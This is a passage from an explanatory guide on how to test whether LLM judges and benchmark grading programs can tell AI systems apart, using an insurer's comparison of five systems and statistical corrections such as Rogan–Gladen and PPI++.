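τ-bench does well on a different control. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, replayed a successful conversation through its grading program, which gave it full marks. When they corrupted a database entry or substituted a wrong answer, the program gave zero. So it catches wrong actions but can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses a request from one that does nothing. A tester who used only one of these controls would have come away with the wrong impression.

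An LLM judge can miss a serious fault even when that fault alone makes an answer useless. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) took 13,472 programs written by a language model and inserted one surplus bracket into some of them. The judge accepted 84.1% of the affected programs before the change and 60.2% after it, so it clearly missed most of the damage. The 84.1% is not its acceptance rate for good answers, because many of the original programs were also wrong.

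The benchmark's scoring rule made this worse. It counts a problem as solved if the evaluator accepts any of 32 attempts, so a lenient judge has 32 chances to accept a wrong program. Putting a bracket in nearly every program lowered the score only from 96.2% to 91.9% under the LLM judge, but from 42.8% to zero when the researchers ran the programs instead.

It is hard to predict which faults an evaluator will find difficult. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* had GPT-4o rate the subtlety of each flawed answer from 1 to 5, and had answers rated below 4 rewritten up to three times. About a fifth still didn't reach 4. The ratings only weakly predicted which answers were hard for seven LLM judges, with a rank correlation of about 0.12 in absolute value. The correlation may be low partly because most answers had similar ratings. Still, the insurer would do better to have its own experts grade the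 faults by the harm they would cause, and use the test to find which ones the evaluator misses.

The weaker system tests the tasks as well as the evaluator, because it can score well if the evaluator misses its faults or if the tasks are too easy. Written answers with planted faults test only the evaluator. The weaker system's quality has to be known from a trusted source, such as checks of its answers by the insurer's staff.

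Suppose System F is right only 20% of the time. The insurer's evaluator would give it 83.4% on average. On 200 tasks, A would lead F by 10.2 points, or 3.2 standard errors, so the benchmark would pass if the insurer compared only those two. But E would lead F by only 3.4 points, about one standard error, although E gives twice as many right answers. Detecting a true gap of 60 points doesn't show that the benchmark can detect one of 20, so the two systems compared should differ by only the smallest amount the insurer cares about.

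### A flat benchmark with two causes

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used several of these controls on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to fetch trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the result with a report on its work. Kimi and Claude, two leading language models, both averaged 97.5 out of 100. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8, so the benchmark wasn't measuring what a language model can do.

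To find out why, the researchers gave prepared submissions to the grading program:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct records with a consistent report | 0.987 |
| Invented records with a consistent report | 0.987 |
| No records, but a tidy report and log | 0.648 |

Combining correct records with a contradictory report lowered the score by 0.398. The program graded the report and never compared the records with the true ones.

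When the researchers compared the records with the true ones, all seven models they tested still tied, with perfect scores, so the weak evaluator had not caused the tie. The software around the models repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, which made all seven submissions identical, byte for byte.

The researchers then made the models do this work themselves. The next table shows how the two ways of grading scored the same runs:

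| Model | Original grading program | Comparison with true records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The original program gave Llama more than half marks for submissions that were entirely wrong. It also gave different scores to four models that had all done the task perfectly.

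When controls fail, a table of scores can't establish that the systems are equal, but the systems don't necessarily differ. The seven models delivered equally good data with the original software, so a buyer of the whole package could have chosen the cheapest, but a buyer who wanted to use the models with other software could not.

This comparison covers one task, with five runs per model, on a benchmark the researchers built. The zeros also partly reflect trouble with submitting records, since Llama could fetch most of them in another test. The grading program for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, performed better. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried one correct and four faulty calls on each of 400 tasks, and the program accepted every correct call and rejected every faulty one.

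### A quality gate that failed nothing

A judge can notice a fault without the fault affecting the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe this in *Catching One in Five*, which covers an AI agent from their company, Lumivate, that takes food and drink orders. They tested the agent with generated conversations, in English and Mandarin, for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge passed or failed each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate pass-or-fail verdict, the gate, determined whether the conversation counted as a failure.

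The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Recurring problems in the study included items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered and orders that went through without a clear confirmation. In another batch, the automatic checks caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%).

The gate missed so much because it did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It failed 121 of an older set of 381 conversations, all because the agent hadn't responded.

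The rubric also lacked the most important categories. Half of the 30 recurring problems that the reviewers identified concerned keeping track of the order, safeguards, recovery from misunderstandings, or safety, which none of the three criteria covered. The gate passed all 220 conversations in one set, although the judge wrote a bug note on 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described a problem with the confirmation or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice. In one scenario that the judge filed under brand voice, a customer with items already in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway.

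Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the rest of the system discarded its notes. The logs directly support the claim that notes were discarded. It is less certain that the judge often detected real defects, because they didn't check its 125 notes against human labels. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge had written notes on 57% of its 220 conversations. If the two sets are comparable, many of the notes were probably false alarms, and a gate that acted on all of them would fail many good conversations. But the two people agreed on only 8 defective conversations, so human reviewers miss defects as well.

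The exact figures shouldn't be applied to other products because they come from one company's study of its own system, with one brand and small counts. Catching none of the 23 defects is still compatible with a true catch rate of up to 14%. The 23 defects rest on one analyst's judgement, and the generated conversations favoured complicated orders, which the gate handled worst.

But the broken connection between the judge and the gate doesn't depend on these counts. Sending a few conversations with deliberately wrong orders through the complete system would very probably have exposed it. Testing the judge alone could have missed it, because the judge did write notes. No statistical correction can recover the true defect rate from the results of a gate that passes everything.

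### Agreement with other benchmarks

A buyer who can't test the evaluator can compare the table with another benchmark of the same ability. If the systems' scores vary widely on the other benchmark, the systems probably differ in some way. If the two benchmarks also rank them in the same order, the ranking becomes more credible, but less than one might expect.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They left out four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median model. The order of models on such a benchmark is largely noise, so it can't confirm or refute another ranking. They dropped four more because answer formats had distorted the results.

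On the remaining 48, tests of different capabilities often agreed as well as tests of the same capability did. Rankings on knowledge tests, for example, resembled those on reasoning tests. Two customer-service benchmarks may therefore agree only because both reflect the models' general ability. A benchmark's name can also be a poor guide to what it measures, as with BBQ, a test of social bias whose accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

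The type of evaluator is also related to how well benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict the agreement between two benchmarks based on whether they test the same concept and use the same scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match of a free answer, and free answers with an LLM judge), both factors predicted agreement, but sharing a format had twice the weight of sharing a concept (0.28 against 0.14). When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, sharing a format had a weight of 0.53, and sharing a concept no longer helped predict agreement.

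LLM judges may agree across benchmarks because they share biases, such as scoring long answers higher. Writing a free answer may also take different skills from choosing an option, and this study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the insurer should look for a second benchmark with a different kind of evaluator, such as a program that checks answers against a database of policies. If it finds only another benchmark with an LLM judge, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either ranking is right.

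With five systems, two rankings also agree by chance fairly often. Only an identical order or one with a single pair of neighbours swapped would be surprising, since a random choice among the 120 possible orders would be that close only about 4% of the time. Desai and colleagues had 53 models of very different sizes, which makes real agreement much easier to detect.

### Telling real equality from a weak evaluator

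Suppose another evaluator accepts 97% of the sound controls and 10% of those with one serious fault, so J is 0.87. If it scored the insurer's five systems within 2 points of each other, on enough tasks to make chance negligible, their true success rates would differ by at most about 2.3 points. This assumes that the evaluator treats the systems' own mistakes like the planted ones. The insurer could then reasonably choose on price for questions like those in the benchmark. With its actual evaluator, whose J is about 0.16, the same 2-point spread could correspond to a true difference of more than 12 points.

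| Result for the controls | Result for the systems | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers score far above those with one serious fault | Tied | The systems are probably similar at that level of fault on these tasks, within the confidence interval |
| Sound answers score far above those with one serious fault | Separated | The order probably reflects quality, if the evaluator treats every system's mistakes alike |
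| Sound answers score far above faulty ones, but a clearly weaker system ties with the rest | Tied | The tasks are probably too easy to show the difference |
| Only empty or irrelevant answers score low | Tied | The systems all give relevant answers, but the scores can't show which are correct |
| Sound and faulty answers score about the same | Separated | The gap probably comes from something other than these faults, such as tone or length |
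| Sound and faulty answers score about the same | Tied | The scores can't show whether the systems differ |

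## Measuring the evaluator's errors on a labelled sample

Planted faults can't show whether the evaluator accepts one system's own mistakes more readily than another's. The insurer needs a labelled sample of real answers to find that out. The sample gives the correct acceptance rate a and the false acceptance rate f for each system. It also gives the share of good answers without any evaluator, which is often more useful than either rate.

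### Drawing and labelling the answers

The insurer picks questions at random from the benchmark and collects every system's answer to each one. Using the same questions for all systems allows a paired comparison later. The choice must not depend on the evaluator's verdicts. If the insurer labelled only accepted answers, for example, the sample would leave out the bad answers that the evaluator rejected, and the estimate of f would be 100%.

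Someone who can judge the answers reliably, such as a claims handler with the policy open, then labels each one good or bad. The labeller shouldn't see the evaluator's verdict or the system's name, because either could influence the label in a doubtful case. Labels biased towards the evaluator's verdicts make the evaluator look better than it is. A second handler should independently label at least some of the answers, with a rule for resolving disagreements fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues assume such a rule and treat its result as the truth, so any remaining labelling mistakes will distort a and f.

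The evaluator then grades the same answers with the same settings as in the benchmark. The insurer counts how many good answers and how many bad answers the evaluator accepted, separately for each system.

Only bad answers give information about f, and good systems produce few of them. A hundred answers from System A contain about 20 bad ones. If the evaluator accepts 16 of these, the estimate of f is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. A hundred answers from System E contain about 60 bad ones, which narrows the interval to 68–88% at the same acceptance rate. A system that is right 95% of the time would produce only five. So it makes sense to keep labelling until each system has produced enough bad answers. Finding fifty bad answers would take about 250 labels for A and 85 for E.

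Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between good and bad answers, starting with a pilot of about ten of each. Their shortcut formula assumes that the evaluator rarely errs, so it doesn't suit the insurer's evaluator. For System E, it gives a ratio of about 0.8 bad answers to each good one, while their full variance formula gives about 3.5.

Pooling the systems can hide the error that matters most. Suppose again that the evaluator accepts 95% of E's bad answers and 80% of everyone else's, which puts E first in the table. With 200 labelled answers per system, the counts would be:

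| System | Good answers | Bad answers | Bad but accepted | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| B | 140 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| C | 120 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| D | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| E | 80 | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 338 | 84.5% |

E ranks first because the evaluator is more lenient with it than with the others. Only the separate error rates show this, since the pooled rate of 84.5% could also come from an evaluator that is equally lenient with all of them.

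### Why raw agreement misleads

Many studies summarise an evaluator by its raw agreement, the share of answers on which its verdict matches the label. Raw agreement depends heavily on the share of answers that are good. In the original example, where a is 97% and f is 80% for every system, the evaluator agrees with the labels on 82% of A's answers but only 51% of E's.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

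κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement pₑ is the share of good answers times the share accepted, plus the share of bad answers times the share rejected. If 90% of the answers are good and the evaluator accepts everything, it agrees with 90% of the labels, so pₒ is 0.9. But pₑ is also 0.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0), so kappa is zero, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator.

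Kappa still varies with the mix of answers. The insurer's evaluator has a kappa of 0.23 on A's answers and 0.14 on E's, but its J is 0.17 on both. J is therefore better for checking whether an evaluator treats two systems alike.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks of paired answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap, 34 to 41 points depending on the judge, to chance agreement.

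The 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report don't seem to cover the same comparisons. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that the human experts called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't specify whether kappa leaves them out too, but their numbers suggest that it doesn't. They put chance agreement at one third, since there are three possible verdicts. If both figures covered the same pairs, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, or 0.70 if chance agreement were one half. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of about 65%, so most of the gap probably comes from ties, on which the judges did much worse.

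RewardBench, whose pairs always have a preferred answer, supports this reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with its labels 95.6% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that implies a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. So raw agreement does overstate a judge's reliability, but the gap isn't always 34 to 41 points.

RewardBench also shows why a sample needs more than one kind of label. Its standard loading program always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct verdict is always "first" and kappa is zero for every judge. When Norman and colleagues put the answers in random order, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.90. Similarly, if the insurer's sample contained only good answers, the insurer could not learn whether its evaluator can tell good answers from bad ones.

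Repeating the evaluation can't replace labels, because an evaluator can repeat its errors. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs again, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of these pairs, and on 37% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as consistent across repeats and also clearly favoured one position.

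A judge's published figures are not much help either. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but ranked 20th on JudgeBench. The insurer should measure its evaluator on answers about insurance.

### Correcting the score

If a and f are known, the formula for the reported score can be solved for the true success rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction:

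θ = (p − f) / J

For System E, with a reported score of 86.8%, it gives (0.868 − 0.80) / 0.17 = 40%, which is right. But the result depends strongly on f:

| Measured f | J | Corrected success rate of E |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.22 | 54% |
| 80% | 0.17 | 40% |
| 85% | 0.12 | 15% |

Dividing by a small J magnifies measurement errors, so an error of one point in the reported score becomes an error of almost six points in the corrected one. The 60 bad answers from E narrowed f only to between 68% and 88%. The corrected success rate is 65% if f is 68%, and below zero if f is 88%.

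Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected rate when n scored answers and a separate labelled sample are available, with m₀ bad and m₁ good answers in the sample:

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / J²

With 200 scored answers from E and 100 labelled ones, the corrected estimate has a 95% interval of 40% plus or minus 47 points, which is too wide to be useful. Counting the good answers among the same 100 labels gives a decent estimate of 40% plus or minus 10 points. To get within 5 points, the insurer would need about 370 labels without the evaluator and about 5,000 with the correction, even with unlimited scored answers and the best split of labels between good and bad answers.

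Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats using the labels alone. If the judge errs equally often on good and bad answers, and unlimited scored answers are available, J must be above about 0.71 for systems that are right about half the time, and higher for other systems. For a system like A, it must be at least 0.78. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, so the correction can be worthwhile on easier tasks.

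### Borrowing another system's error rates

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a and f on one system and use them for all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample. With Mistral Large as the judge, the biology questions gave these results:

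| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Good answers accepted (a) | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Bad answers accepted (f) | 65.2% | 60.5% | |
| J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Judge's score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

The judge ranked the weaker model first, and the shared correction widened that model's lead. The 95% interval around the −33.0 runs from −49.3 to −19.4, so a reader would have been very confident in the wrong winner. When two systems share a and f, f cancels out of the difference and the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by J, so a shared correction can widen the gap but never reverse the ranking.

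The same thing would happen to the insurer if the evaluator accepted 95% of E's bad answers. Correcting with the pooled f of 84.5% would put E at 90%, when its true rate is 40%, and A at 73%, when its true rate is 80%.

Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to help anyone choose between the models.

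Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. In biology the interval ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which would have been a clear warning against using a shared correction. But a shared correction can still mislead when the difference isn't significant. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, and the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points, although the two models were really 0.3 points apart.

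Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by about 39 points, so the 2.5-point gap between the scores it gave them was almost exactly right.

In this task, the labels recorded whether the final answer was correct, while the judge had to assess the reasoning, so it may have rejected some correct answers for poor reasoning. That could explain part of Gemma's low acceptance rate. It doesn't make the shared correction any safer, because evaluators in practice often measure something slightly different from the labels.

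### Starting from the labels

Prediction-powered inference works the other way round. It starts with the share of good answers in the labelled sample and uses the evaluator's verdicts only for a small adjustment. The tuned version, PPI++, estimates:

θ = share of good labels + λ × (share accepted among unlabelled answers − share accepted among labelled answers)

If the evaluator accepted more of the labelled answers than of the rest, the sample was probably a little too favourable, so the estimate moves down. The weight λ on this adjustment depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. For System A, λ would be about 0.45 with plenty of unlabelled answers. If the evaluator accepted 96% of the labelled answers and 93% of the others, the estimate would fall by about 1.4 points. If the verdicts carry no information, λ is close to zero and the estimate is just the share of good labels.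 A weak evaluator does little harm to the estimate because the calculation doesn't divide by J.

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that with large samples PPI++ is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the votes used as labels, the average width of 90% intervals was 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

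That is a big improvement, though over a poor method. A tenth of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models. By the usual formula, those labels alone give 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so there is no sign that the judges' verdicts added any precision.

Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample contains a different share of good answers from the benchmark. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as a and f are the same in both. The objection matters for anyone who reuses old labels, but not for the insurer, which draws its sample at random from the answers it wants to assess. PPI++ also made an error in Fiedler's biology test, where it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8.

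Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the success rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the labels, by default a 75% interval. This prevents the estimate from drifting to implausible error rates when labels are scarce. The restriction adds some bias, because a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time. They report a mean squared error up to roughly 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to roughly 30% lower when they also group the answers by the judge's confidence. The first gain is about the same as that from adding 10% more labels.

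Such bounds wouldn't make the insurer's evaluator usable. It accepted 48 of 60 bad answers, which gives a 75% interval for f of about 73% to 85%. As f rises across that interval, the Rogan–Gladen correction for E falls from about 58% to 15%.

### How many labels an evaluator can save

The variance formula that Chen, Lu and colleagues give for PPI++ leads to a simple upper limit. With unlimited unlabelled answers, the share of labels that the evaluator makes unnecessary is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels:

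share saved = J² θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

For the insurer's five systems, the saving is between 6% and 8%. A hundred labels used with the evaluator are about as informative as 107 or 108 without it. If the insurer labels 100 of the benchmark's 200 answers, the saving is halved because only 100 unlabelled answers remain.

The table shows the limit for System A with evaluators that all accept 97% of good answers:

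| Bad answers accepted (f) | J | Labels saved at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 | 8% |
| 65% | 0.32 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.77 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 75% |

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a more general limit in a 2025 ICLR paper. If a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can save more than half of the labels. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this limit follows from the formula above. If the system and the judge are each right 80% of the time, the most informative judge rejects all the bad answers and an equal number of good ones, which saves 37.5% of the labels. The saving approaches 50% only as the system's accuracy approaches 100%.

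This is an obstacle when evaluating the newest systems, since there may be no judge that clearly outperforms them. But the condition concerns accuracy on the task at hand, and a judge with a reference answer can be far more accurate than the system. In Han, Zhou and Yuan's study of solar-cell questions, the error rates for Claude Opus 5.5 with computed reference answers imply a saving of about 96%.

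However, an evaluator that is more accurate than the system may still save little. The insurer's evaluator judges 82% of A's answers correctly, slightly more than the 80% that A gets right, so the limit of one half doesn't apply, but the evaluator still saves only 8%.

### What the verdicts show without labels

Ranking systems takes less information than estimating their success rates. Given enough answers, a pass-or-fail evaluator preserves the true order if J is positive and a and f are the same for every system. The insurer therefore doesn't have to know a or f to rank the systems, but it does need labels to check that neither varies between them.

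With three or more levels, even identical error rates are not enough. Suppose an answer earns 0 points if it is wrong, 1 if it is correct but incomplete and 2 if it is complete. A judge rates two invented systems, X and Y, and its verdicts are compatible with both of the explanations below:

| | X: wrong / incomplete / complete | X: average | Y: wrong / incomplete / complete | Y: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
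| Judge's verdicts | 45% / 10% / 45% | 1.00 | 40% / 30% / 30% | 0.90 |
| True quality if the judge is always right | 45% / 10% / 45% | 1.00 | 40% / 30% / 30% | 0.90 |
| True quality if the judge marks half of the incomplete answers as wrong | 35% / 20% / 45% | 1.10 | 10% / 60% / 30% | 1.20 |

X is better under the first explanation and Y under the second. The judge treats both systems alike in each case, so collecting more of its verdicts would not show which explanation is true. On a scale with more than two grades, unlike a pass-or-fail scale, errors can shrink some steps between grades more than others, which puts systems with many answers at those steps at a disadvantage.

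A labelled sample shows how often the judge gives each rating to answers of each true level, which makes it possible to correct for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to scales with several levels and test it in a simulation with six levels and a judge that avoids the extremes. Of 1,000 items, 250 belonged to the fourth level, but the judge put about 312 there. With 200 labels, the corrected estimate was about 265. But the number of error rates to estimate grows with the square of the number of levels, so long scales need many labels.

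### When to drop the evaluator

The insurer can start by labelling each system's answers to the same 100 questions and comparing the labels directly. In the example, A would score about 80% and E about 40%. The 95% interval for the 40-point gap would be roughly 28 to 52 points, which is enough to choose between the two systems without using the evaluator.

If the systems are still too close to rank, the insurer can use the same labels to decide whether to keep the evaluator. A reasonable rule is to drop it and label more answers if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels is below about 0.2 for any of the systems being compared, because it would then save less than a fifth of the labels. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but the insurer's evaluator, at 0.06 to 0.08, is far below any sensible value. Above the threshold, PPI++ with separate labels for each system is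 the safer way to use the verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen correction is worth considering only when J is high and the labelled answers come from a different mix than the benchmark's.

Direct labelling also takes fewer answers than one might expect, because the labels show the true gap instead of a sixth of it. The table gives the approximate number of answers per system for an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the 5% level, assuming independent errors:

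| Comparison | True gap (points) | Labelled answers | Answers graded by the weak evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 40 | 20 | 300 |
| A and C | 20 | 80 | 1,000 |
| A and B | 10 | 290 | 3,640 |

The last column also assumes that the evaluator has the same error rates for both systems. If a claims handler needs ten minutes per answer and costs $60 an hour, 100 labels for each of the five systems cost $5,000. If each wrong answer costs the insurer $5, choosing E over A would cost it about $151,000 over 100,000 questions.

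## Changing the evaluation so that it separates systems

If the insurer compares systems only once, labelling their answers by hand is often enough. If it expects to repeat the comparison with every new model, repairing the evaluation may be cheaper. The right repair depends on what the earlier tests showed.

| Diagnosis | Change | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator accepts faulty answers because it can't check them | Reference answers, or a program that checks the outcome | Expert time to write and update them | A wrong or narrow reference rejects good answers |
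| The evaluator has nowhere to record a fault | New rubric categories that affect the verdict | New instructions, and regrading of old answers | The evaluator fills in the new category from its general impression |
| Good systems succeed on nearly every task | Harder tasks | Expert time to write and check them | The evaluator can't mark the harder tasks |
| The scale is too coarse to show which good answer is better | Direct comparison of answers | More evaluator calls | The evaluator chooses by style |
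| The gaps are smaller than the noise | More tasks or more raters | Rises with every answer rated | A biased order looks more certain |

When several of these problems occur together, the insurer should fix the evaluator first, because harder questions and larger samples help little if the evaluator can't mark the answers correctly.

### Giving the evaluator something to check against

Reference answers made the largest difference for all three judges in Han and colleagues' solar-cell study. If a claims handler who costs $60 an hour needs 20 minutes for each reference, references for 200 questions cost the insurer $4,000. Labelling five systems' answers to the same questions costs $10,000 at ten minutes per answer. Labelling the next five systems' answers costs another $10,000, but the references can be reused.

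Suppose the evaluator, given the references, still accepts 97% of good answers but only 10% of bad ones, so J is 0.87. The reported gap between A and B then grows from 1.7 points to 8.7, and the number of tasks needed to detect it falls from about 3,640 to 380.

However, a narrow reference can lead the evaluator to reject correct answers. If the reference mentions only the thirty-day waiting period, for example, the evaluator may reject an answer that correctly adds an exception for customers who switch from another policy. References also go out of date when the insurer changes its policies.

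For tasks that change a record, such as registering a claim, a program can compare the database with the expected result. This costs little per run, but the program needs to be tested with an agent that does nothing, a check that τ-bench failed.

### Adding rubric categories and harder tasks

A rubric that covers only tone, clarity and helpfulness doesn't penalize a false waiting period, just as the ordering agent's rubric didn't penalize mistakes in the cart. The insurer could add a category that checks whether every statement agrees with the policy. But if the total is a plain average of, for example, five categories, an answer that fails this one and gets full marks on the others still scores 80%. An answer should therefore have to agree with the policy to pass.

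The change is easy to make, but the judge may not score the new category independently of the others. In Feuer and colleagues' study, the judges gave nearly the same ranking on most criteria. The insurer can check for this with its controls. A planted error about the waiting period should lower the score in the new category but not the score for tone.

Harder tasks help when the evaluator works but even a clearly weaker system does well. They should be hard in the same way as the customers' questions, and questions that call-centre staff had to pass to a specialist are a good source. Keeping only the questions that a current system got wrong is riskier. If 2% of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and System A fails 5% of the others, A appears to fail about 69 questions, 20 of them because the reference is wrong. The new test would also be biased against A.

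Harder questions are often harder for the judge too, so the insurer needs new controls for them. If harder questions widened a true gap from 5 points to 20, the reported gap would widen by only 2.6 points with the original evaluator.

### Direct comparison of answers

A judge may give two acceptable answers the same score even when it could tell which is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much information is lost in such ties. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores included in the data.

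Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. This global correlation depends on both how well the judge detects prompts that get poor answers from every model and how well it identifies the best answer to a particular prompt. To measure the second ability separately, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores and correlated what remained. This within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

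GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available score values and gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs. Three of the four candidates came from the same model, so many of the answers were probably similar, but only 16% of pairs tied under the reference scores.

Landesberg then measured how well the judge picked among the four answers. The possible gain is the average quality from always picking the best answer minus the average from picking at random. For example, if four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74, so the possible gain is 0.16. GPT-5's picks achieved 21.0% of the possible gain, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%.

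Landesberg says a global correlation can still be adequate for comparing whole systems, but that seems too generous when every system answers the same prompts. A judge that scored only prompt difficulty could have a high global correlation and still give every system the same average. A buyer should therefore ask for the within-prompt figure here too. Ties do less harm in system comparisons, though, because small differences on the untied answers add up over many prompts.

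Landesberg also had judges compare answers directly, in several tests:

| Test | Judge | Gain captured with separate scores | Gain captured with direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four answers, 3,741 prompts, most comparisons missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Four answers, 100 prompts, all six pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
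| Four answers, 40 prompts, all six pairs compared | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The 61.2% is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer that the judge almost always recognised. When Landesberg added the bad answers to the main test, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

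But the easy pairs don't explain the whole improvement. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it rated them separately, although the reference preferred one. When it compared the answers directly, it picked the preferred one in 78.5% of these pairs. Even if all 500 easy pairs were among them and GPT-5 got every one right, it would have been right on about 75% of the rest, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

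In the stricter four-answer tests, direct comparison used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring and captured less of the gain with both judges. These tests were small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that figures from different rows can't be compared. Still, the tests show that a buyer can't assume direct comparison will help.

A better judge may help more than a different format. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 as the judge captured 69.4% of the gain with separate scores, while Llama 3.3 70B captured 18.6%.

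### Fewer ties are not more information

A judge that has to choose between two answers will always produce an order, even if it knows nothing about the subject, so removing ties doesn't necessarily make its judgments more accurate. Landesberg found that adjusting the judges' scores for response length broke many ties and raised the captured gain by 2.6 points on average, but the judges agreed less often with the reference about which answer was better. Landesberg also found that averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

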